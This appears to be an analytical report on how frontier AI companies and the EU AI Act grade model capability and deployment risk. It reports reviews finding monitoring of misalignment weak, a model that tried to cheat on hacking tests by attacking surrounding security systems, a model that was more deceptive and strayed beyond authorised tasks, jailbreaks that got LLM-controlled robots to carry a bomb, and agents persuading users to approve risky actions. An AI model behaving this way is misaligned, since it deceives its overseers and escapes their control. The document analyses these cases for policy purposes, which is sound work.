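Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said the wait could become longer. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legislation to include speed limits on AI that improves itself, along with testing, auditing and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

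### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough.

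This is an inability argument, so it weakens as models become more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. In November, METR published a separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had much greater access for that work, but the assessment says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence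 METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two informed groups could therefore agree about how dangerous the same models were but disagree about their grade. If a law based permission on the grade alone, that disagreement would become a dispute over whether the models were legal.

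### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

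In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Experts then tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a single web file let it run commands on the user's computer. It also found a way for an ordinary user of the operating system to take full control. On 1 September, Astra became the first model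 OpenAI designated as Critical.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later. So under OpenAI's policy, a Critical grade raises the safeguards required for release but does not prohibit it. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It held back certain larger training runs for longer while it raised the security requirements, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

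OpenAI reports two main improvements in Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to stop the attempts that the model doesn't refuse. The other test gave models very hard hacking tasks along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. In the tests that simulated the original benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

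OpenAI also restricted access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. It planned to offer them first to a small group of testers before expanding access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a model that refuses a wider range of requests. The ExploitBench results come from the Daybreak Blue version, not the one most customers use. One set of weights can therefore have different practical capabilities for different users, so a law that refers to "the model's capability level" would need to specify which version to grade.

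The reported reason for OpenAI's next delay was the model's behaviour, not its capability. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had released a predecessor with Critical hacking ability because it judged the safeguards and that model's behaviour good enough. A rule based only on capability would probably have treated the two models alike.

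### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company also takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. It runs early warning tests so it can prepare before a model reaches one of these levels.

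For most of these levels, the framework recommends how tightly to secure the model's weights. The company also reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant level. For the levels on automated research, it extends this review to large-scale internal use, because a developer could do most of the dangerous work with a model that it never releases.

The level for manipulation is unusual because it concerns what a model could do through conversation alone, by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A chat window can reach millions of people and gives the model time to persuade them, so for this capability it may be more dangerous than a machine with motors, which a drone regulator would rank as the greater risk.

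### What a crossed threshold restricts

The three companies attach similar consequences to their thresholds.

| Restriction | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Trusted users may receive exemptions from content filters | Advanced hacking functions go to testers first, then to defenders | No general list; the safety case may justify limits |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring and searches for ways around them | Refusals, filters and monitors that can stop a task | Protections that the company reviews before release |
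| Weight security | Higher against stronger attackers | Required from the High level | A recommended degree for most levels |
| Internal use | Monitoring, and a 14-day wait before new models help build later ones | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Review of large-scale use at the automated-research levels |
| Form factor and actuators | No specific limits | No specific limits | No specific limits |

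These policies barely mention machines. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy mentions robotics only as a field of research that AI might accelerate. It refers several times to "product surfaces" but doesn't distinguish between them.

The threshold for misaligned AI is the part of Anthropic's safety policy that comes closest to a rule about where an AI may be deployed. It depends partly on how people use a system, because it applies only to AI that they rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could fall below the threshold in a homework app and above it in a laboratory where it helps train its successor. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, and possibly later in government and other high-stakes settings.

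OpenAI adapts one safeguard to the product. When its monitors detect possible misbehaviour by Astra in ChatGPT or the programming agent Codex, they may pause the task and prompt the user to review the next action. When customers connect to Astra through their own software, the task stops. This difference makes sense because there may be nobody watching the customer's software. But stopping mid-task would be unsafe for a robot lifting a patient or a drone in flight.

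On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation about "dots", agents that are always on and can handle many kinds of task. The company said it had built them on existing model and agent capabilities. If so, Astra's capability grade need not change, even though an agent that runs all day has more opportunities to act without supervision than a chatbot that responds only when prompted. A rule that graded surfaces separately would treat dots as a new deployment.

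The gap is understandable because these policies are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a model can help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid without controlling any motor. A robot that breaks one person's arm is a matter for product safety law. Google DeepMind handles physical safety separately, through work such as its ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise physically dangerous instructions. A model below every company threshold may still be unsafe in a car, because none of the thresholds measures driving.

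### General scores and particular machines

*Humanity's First Exam*, a study by Kelly and colleagues, found that strong models are less consistent than their best attempts suggest. It also shows how an average can hide a weakness that matters in a particular deployment. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with those mistakes than with mistakes about text.

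Suppose a model gets 3% of such questions wrong and half of the questions depend on images. If 73% of its errors are visual, it fails about 4.4% of the visual questions and 1.6% of the others. An office assistant making 20 text-based judgments in a row would get all of them right about 72% of the time. A camera-guided robot making 20 visual judgments would do so only 41% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, and a real robot could look again. Even so, a regulator who used the 97% average for both products would overestimate the robot's reliability.

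Experiments with robots have found a larger gap. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner on errands related to delivering butter, such as finding the right package and noticing that the recipient had moved. Separate software handled the basic movements, so the test mainly measured planning, spatial reasoning and social understanding. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, compared with 95% for people controlling the same robot. Models with extra training for physical reasoning did no better than general ones. Current models would probably score higher than those tested, which are more than a year old, but models of that generation were already beating specialists on difficult written science exams.

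Refusals learned in conversation may not carry over to robots. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) describes attacks on three robotic systems that used language models, including a commercial robot dog. All three accepted harmful instructions, such as carrying a bomb to a target. Developers have since strengthened their models against such tricks, but a dangerous physical command can look harmless to a text filter. "Walk forward three metres" contains no forbidden knowledge, but it is dangerous if a staircase or a child is in front of the robot.

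General grades can also overlook dangerous systems with only one skill. A small program that recognises a face and steers a drone towards it might fail every question on a general exam, use a tiny fraction of a frontier model's compute and cross none of the company thresholds. Conversely, Astra's ability to attack browsers is a good reason to keep it off an industrial control network, but has little bearing on whether it would be safe in a toy that has no network connection and can only play recorded sentences.

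A grade meant for deployment decisions would need several components, such as hacking, biology, manipulation, visual reliability and control of movement. For each place an AI might be deployed, a regulator would look only at the components the AI could use there. A factory arm with no outside connection might require a high minimum score for vision but no cap on biological knowledge, while a public chatbot might require the cap but not the minimum. This would take more testing than a single score, and testers would have to repeat the physical tests for each type of machine, because a model that can steer a vacuum cleaner may not be able to steer a wheelchair.

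## Two separate scales in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). A system is a finished product, such as a recruitment tool, and a model is the trained component inside it. The Act attaches separate duties to the system's use and the model's capability, and no article combines the two into a single permission.

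### Four levels for uses

The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The highest consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring and untargeted scraping of images to build facial-recognition databases. High-risk uses are legal if the companies involved meet detailed requirements. Some other uses carry only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The remaining uses, which include most AI, have almost no requirements.

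The risk level can depend on the setting as well as the software. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop could use the same software on its customers if it met the high-risk requirements and other laws allowed it.

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body before sale. The second applies when the AI's use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

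A provider (the company that puts a system on the market under its own name) can claim an exemption for a listed use that poses no significant risk, for example because the AI performs a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not, because it profiles people, and profiling in a listed use is always high-risk. The provider makes this judgment itself but must document it and register the system.

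The high-risk requirements amount to a minimum rule. CMS's *High-risk AI systems* lists representative data, technical documentation and automatic logs among them. Providers must also manage risks, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, for which the Act gives no figure. The Act therefore leaves it to technical standards, most of which are unfinished, and to the provider's judgment whether a recruitment tool may misjudge 1% or 10% of applicants.

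### A compute threshold for models

The scale for models has one main dividing line, which separates general-purpose models that pose systemic risk from those that don't. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time, or from others with equivalent impact. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

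The example model in the previous section took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion training tokens instead of 20 trillion, it would have taken 9.6 × 10²⁴ and stayed under, although its capabilities would probably have been much the same.

The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act provides ways to correct it. A provider can argue that its model's actual capabilities create no systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria include the model's autonomy, the tools it can access and how many people use it, so where a model is deployed can affect its classification.

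The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, but whether to raise or lower it is not obvious. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But if systemic risk comes from the most advanced models of the time, the threshold should rise as those models grow.

Providers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one of the Code's commitments, which is that companies decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors that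 work, and who provides assurance.

It is less clear how far these duties apply inside the laboratory. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But a company that builds a model into its own internal systems is exempt from the model rules only if, among other conditions, the model has no systemic risk. The rules might therefore cover OpenAI staff's use of a frontier model but not a research model that escaped during a test.

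### Whether the scales meet

No provision of the Act forbids a systemic-risk model on a particular surface, and none requires a weaker model there. In the general rule described at the start, the evidence *e* can depend on both the capability *c* and the surface *s*. The AI Act's requirements are closer to

*e*(*c*, *s*) = *m*(*c*) + *u*(*s*),

where *m*(*c*) stands for the duties attached to the model and *u*(*s*) for those attached to the use. There is no third term for the combination.

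Suppose a water company wants to use AI to prevent dangerous pressure in its pipes, which is a high-risk use. A frontier model with expert hacking skills and a small model trained only on pump data would face the same requirements for that use. The frontier model's developer would have extra duties, but those duties would be the same if people used the model only to write poems. The system's provider must identify foreseeable risks, so a careful provider might consider the model's hacking skills. The Act's cybersecurity requirement is less useful here because it mainly concerns attacks on the AI by outsiders, rather than attacks by the AI on the network around it.

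Separate scales do have advantages. With 50 models and 100 uses, assessors would grade 150 items instead of 5,000 pairings. The scale for uses also covers weak AI in sensitive settings. For example, a crude CV filter can discriminate against thousands of applicants even if its training took a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations.

Capability affects the scale for uses in two places. One is the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk, especially if its capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promoted them. A disclaimer would therefore protect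 a provider much less than it protects American makers of medical chatbots. A provider could still avoid the high-risk duties, however capable its system, by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials.

The other is the newest ban, which covers AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added it to the Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider may not sell a system, even one built for another purpose, if the system's capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible and it lacks reasonable safeguards. This is a maximum rule, because the ability makes the system illegal to sell unless the provider adds safeguards. But it covers only one kind of output, applies at any level of compute, and does not vary with the surface.

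The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It could perhaps use that power to keep a dangerous model out of certain products, but the Act does not specify any such products.

### One model in three products

Suppose a developer runs a chat service on a model it trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. It also licenses the model to a company that sells CV-sorting software, and to a forklift manufacturer that uses a version of it to recognise people and trigger an emergency brake. The developer's duties for the model are the same in all three cases, but the other duties differ.

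| Product | Duties of the company that sells it | Duties of the organisation that uses it | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-sorting tool (high-risk, listed use) | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and logs, allow human oversight, achieve suitable accuracy | Follow the instructions, assign a competent overseer, keep logs, inform workers and applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Forklift emergency brake (safety component) | Meet machinery law, with AI requirements to follow | Meet workplace-safety law | 20 January 2027 for machinery law; 2 August 2028 at the latest for the AI requirements |
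| Chat service (transparency duties) | Tell users that they are talking to an AI, and mark generated content | Disclose deepfakes and some published AI text | 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for marking content from older systems |

Most duties for the CV tool fall on the software company, even though it may know less about the model than the developer. If the tool consistently ranks older applicants too low, the software company has to find and correct the fault. It must have a written agreement with the developer about the information and technical access it will receive. The employer needs someone who can recognise a bad ranking and overrule it.

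An employer could also set up the ordinary chat service to rank applicants. If the service was not already high-risk, this would change its intended purpose and could make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of the software company's duties. The chat company would normally have to help with documentation and testing, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its service into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored this condition would need to produce extensive evidence while knowing very little about the model.

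The rules for the chat service itself are already in force. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that legislators had deferred the high-risk rules but not the disclosure rules. The Commission's draft guidelines could also put the service in the high-risk class if the developer markets it for every purpose.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

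The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the start of the rules for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

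The delay also widens an exemption for existing products. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a CV tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early, and they will want to know whether replacing the AI model inside a tool counts as a significant change.

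Another amendment clarifies what a safety component is. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that plans a forklift's routes to save battery power would probably not qualify. The emergency brake does, because it is meant to prevent injuries and people could be hurt if it failed.

The most disputed change moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section B, which already included cars, trains and drones. The high-risk requirements can therefore apply directly to AI in a toy or a lift, but not to AI in an industrial robot. The legislators expect each sector's own laws to include equivalent requirements. For machinery, the Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (secondary legislation)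 that apply by 2 August 2028.

### Machinery law from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026). The regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists them, and two involve AI: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

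Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a category belongs on this strictest list if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. The Commission judges the risk by factors such as how severe the injury is, whether it is reversible, how many people are exposed and whether they can avoid it. The size of the model is not a factor, so this approach is closer to how regulators grade drones than to the compute threshold.

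The regulation also bars self-evolving control systems from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and requires that it be possible to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must enable the system to record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. The limit on task and movement space restricts the surface directly, as a geographical boundary does for a drone.

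It is unclear which AI systems the phrase "self-evolving" covers. Many vision models learn during training and stay fixed after sale. If the phrase covers only systems that keep changing in use, a forklift manufacturer with a fixed model might avoid the compulsory outside assessment. The brake might then also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, because the product route into that class requires such an assessment.

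The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, so a cleaning robot sold for the home may face different rules from a similar one sold to a warehouse.

### The dispute over double regulation

The case for moving machinery is that manufacturers would otherwise have had to comply with two overlapping laws. A forklift manufacturer might have had to assess the same brake for the same collision risk under both, and wait for separate standards and guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, lists the absence of overlapping machinery rules among the reform's main results. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Legislators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over the product laws in Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

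For products that stayed in Section A, such as medical devices and toys, the legislators chose a narrower solution. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commission will be able to limit AI Act requirements where a product law already has similar ones. The final text allows this only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

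Trade unions object that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping into its path. The driver brakes just in time, but has no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the AI Act's safeguards, and they blame lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

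The Omnibus itself gives some support to their objection to the overlap argument. Its preamble describes the AI Act's requirements as complementing product laws without duplicating them, and points to articles that let manufacturers combine the paperwork. Removing machinery was unnecessary if those articles work, and if they don't, it is hard to see why toys and lifts should stay.

The unions' claim about lost protection needs qualification. The AI Act's high-risk requirements had never applied to forklifts, and even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the new timetable would have delayed them until at least August 2028. Ståhl and Romani also say that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It does cover less than the AI Act, which also has rules on data quality and bias, but its recording requirement addresses part of their forklift example. But manufacturers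 keep those records to show authorities that the machine complies, so the driver or a safety representative may not be able to see them.

The delegated acts may also omit the AI Act's requirement, in Article 26, that employers tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. The Commission must carry over the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, but Article 26 is not on that list. Other EU law already requires employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new equipment, though the AI Act's duty was more specific.

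Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the reform from the opposite side. She thinks the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave Brussels more time. This understates the changes for machinery manufacturers, who will follow a different law, and for providers of image generators, who face a new ban. It describes the CV tool's case more fairly, since the tool is still high-risk and will have to meet essentially the same requirements 16 months later than planned.

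The extra time is useful only if the standards are published. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. If the Commission's delegated acts for machinery are also late, forklift manufacturers will have no AI Act requirements to follow instead.

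## Proposals that set permissions by capability level

The EU AI Act grades models and uses separately, but several proposals would use both grades together to decide what a system is permitted to do. Most come from papers and essays, and no government has adopted any. They differ on whether a more capable system should get more freedom or less.

### Aguirre's five risk tiers

In 2025 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous at once. Its appendixes set out five risk tiers based on those three properties. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out complex real-world tasks with little human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it handles many kinds of task, including some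 its developers did not train it for, and learns new ones well. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which for a general model means a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use; possibly a safety case, approved by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
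| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels, plus independent audits, approved by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The national authority's approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees such a limit on risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to malicious use |
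| RT-4 | Also exceeds 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is general but neither autonomous nor expert by these definitions, so it would be in RT-1. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would also be in RT-1, because it is expert at one task but is neither general nor autonomous. Today's frontier models match experts in many fields, and developers routinely turn them into agents, so they would be in RT-3 or above.

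A developer could lower a system's tier by leaving out one of the properties. For example, a company that wants to automate a warehouse could stay out of RT-3 with a system that can only move pallets. Aguirre's liability proposal gives developers another reason to do this. Developers of AI that is strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. Ordinary liability would apply if a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive. To qualify as passive, a system would have to stay passive even after modest modification.

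The conditions on training are harder to apply, because a developer cannot be sure in advance which tier a model will reach. A company that expected a model with two strengths and got one with three would have trained it without the approval that RT-3 requires. The training cap avoids this problem, since the developer can calculate the training compute beforehand.

Aguirre also counts compute more broadly than most thresholds do. If developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, the total includes both training runs. A small model trained with 10²⁴ operations would therefore exceed the cap if the larger one used 2 × 10²⁷. This closes a gap in ordinary compute thresholds, but inspectors would need to know where the training data came from.

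### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose limiting autonomy directly, through a digital certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The five levels describe the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A company's agent for buying office supplies might hold a certificate at the approver level, which would require a person to sign off on each payment. The certificate would become invalid if the company gave the agent a tool for editing its accounts database.

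The issuer could be a government body, a non-profit or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a narrower kind of safety case meant to show that the agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy. The issuer would then check this claim with private tests.

The researchers suggest finding an agent's level by first having it work alone, then gradually adding help from a user until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, which may differ from how much it will ask for. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round, so it would not count as fully autonomous, even though it would run unsupervised in practice. Issuers would also have to check whether an agent stops at the points where it is supposed to ask.

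A certificate's value also depends on how attentive the user is. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a person's approval first, and the two pose similar risks if the person can approve with one click. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

The certificate describes a deployment surface more fully than Aguirre's tiers do because it names the tools and the environment. It doesn't specify which level of autonomy is acceptable for flying a drone or setting an insulin dose, so a regulator would have to decide that separately.

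### Three tiers of access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) focuses on who may use a system and on what terms. Tier 1 is for learning and contains deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development. Its users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring, with stricter conditions for more capable systems. Tier 3 is for frontier systems and high-consequence work. Only vetted organisations get access, every use is recorded, and the provider can withdraw access at any time. Developers may not publish the weights of a Tier 3 model.

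An evaluator would grade each system on four axes:

- capability, estimated from training compute, benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests;
- autonomy, from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment;
- the consequences of errors or misuse in its field, with biological design, critical infrastructure, defence, aviation, financial markets and mass communication as the named examples;
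- its declared purpose and its safety record.

Each axis suggests a tier, and the highest one decides:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>).

A language tutor for schools would be in Tier 3 if it ran on a frontier model, because declaring an educational purpose cannot lower the tier. Toh and Jain want an independent evaluation body to assign the tiers. They also propose a maximum capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system for any user.

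Toh and Jain concede that limiting access to frontier AI concentrates capability in fewer hands. They would reduce this concentration by keeping Tier 2 broad and letting vetted researchers and auditors into Tier 3.

### One model under both schemes

Suppose the general-purpose model in the four-product example matches experts in many fields but is less capable than frontier models. Developers can easily build agents on it, and it is far below Aguirre's compute caps. Its capability alone would put it in Toh and Jain's Tier 2. The table applies both schemes to the four products, with two versions of the insulin software, and adds a small specialist model for comparison.

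| Product | Aguirre | Toh and Jain | Reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | RT-3 | Tier 2 | Aguirre counts the agent that someone could easily build from the model; Toh and Jain grade a system that only answers prompts |
| Browser agent with payment credentials | RT-3 | Tier 3, or Tier 2 if the user confirms each payment | Toh and Jain's tier depends on how much authority the user delegates |
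| Delivery drone | RT-3 | Tier 3 | Both are strict, Aguirre because of the model and Toh and Jain because of aviation |
| Insulin software that controls a pump | RT-3 | Tier 3 | Toh and Jain put autonomous operation in the top tier |
| Insulin software that advises a nurse | RT-3 | Tier 2 | Medicine is not one of Toh and Jain's named high-consequence fields |
| Small language model that can only set insulin doses, controlling a pump | RT-1, or RT-2 if it matches specialists | Tier 3 | Aguirre counts how many properties are strong; Toh and Jain use the highest axis |

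Some of these placements are debatable. Toh and Jain may have meant their list of fields only as examples, in which case a regulator could add medicine. A chat service with hundreds of millions of users might count as mass communication and move to Tier 3. Whether people can "easily" turn Aguirre's chat model into an agent depends partly on who controls the model. Customers of a hosted service can use only the tools its provider allows, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add their own.

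Aguirre's scheme treats the general model the same way in every product, so it restricts the model more than the product it is used in. A homework helper built on the model would need a kill switch and a guarantee against major harm, just as a drone would. The small dosing model would need a full safety case if it set doses as well as a specialist, because it would then be strong in two properties. A version that set doses less well would be strong only in autonomy, so it might need less evidence even though it would be more likely to injure the patient.

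Toh and Jain correctly identify the insulin pump as dangerous, but the Tier 3 conditions suit that danger poorly. Identity checks and usage logs help against misuse, whereas the main danger to a diabetic is a wrong dose. Withdrawing access could even stop the patient's insulin. Their safety axis covers whether the system has passed dangerous-capability tests and whether its safeguards withstand tampering, but not whether it is accurate enough for the job. A regulator would need to add a minimum accuracy requirement like those for medical devices.

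Their scheme also covers only language models and the agents built on them. It would not cover a small vision program that steers a drone, while Aguirre's scheme would at least count the program's autonomy.

### Permissions for company agents and robots

In the ExxonMobil scheme that Zheng and colleagues describe, an agent that improves from C3 to C4 becomes eligible for more autonomy. Under Toh and Jain's rule, the same improvement could move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3, where fewer people are allowed to use it. The difference is reasonable because ExxonMobil mainly wants to know whether an agent can do a job for the company, while Toh and Jain worry about what outsiders could do with it.

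ExxonMobil also considers whether an agent's actions can be reversed. An agent at level A3 may act only if a person approves the action, the company can undo it, or some other measure limits the damage. Zheng and colleagues contrast a programming agent, whose changes engineers can roll back, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

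Eide and Holt cap a robot's autonomy regardless of its skill. Their autonomy scale is separate from ExxonMobil's and runs from A0, for remote control by a person, to A5, which no robot can yet qualify for. A robot that physically helps someone may go no higher than A2, with live supervision. In clinical procedures the cap is A1, so the robot is at most an instrument used by a health professional. Another cap depends on how the robot learns. It is A4 if the robot's software stays fixed between approved updates, A3 if the robot learns on site, and A2 if it learns from a whole fleet, unless each site controls the updates.

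A robot that delivers meals and learns on site could therefore reach A3, while one that injects insulin would stay at A1 however well it performed. The cap protects patients from an overconfident robot, but it could also exclude a machine that is safer than the available staff. The same cap on insulin pumps would rule out the automatic controllers that the FDA already permits.

Eide and Holt also keep the parts of the capability grade separate. In their worked example, a care-home robot averages 857 across eight dimensions, with safety and transparency counting double. But it scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750, so it receives conditional approval and starts under closer supervision. The scores are invented, but they show how a minimum for each skill can reveal a weakness that isn't apparent from the average.

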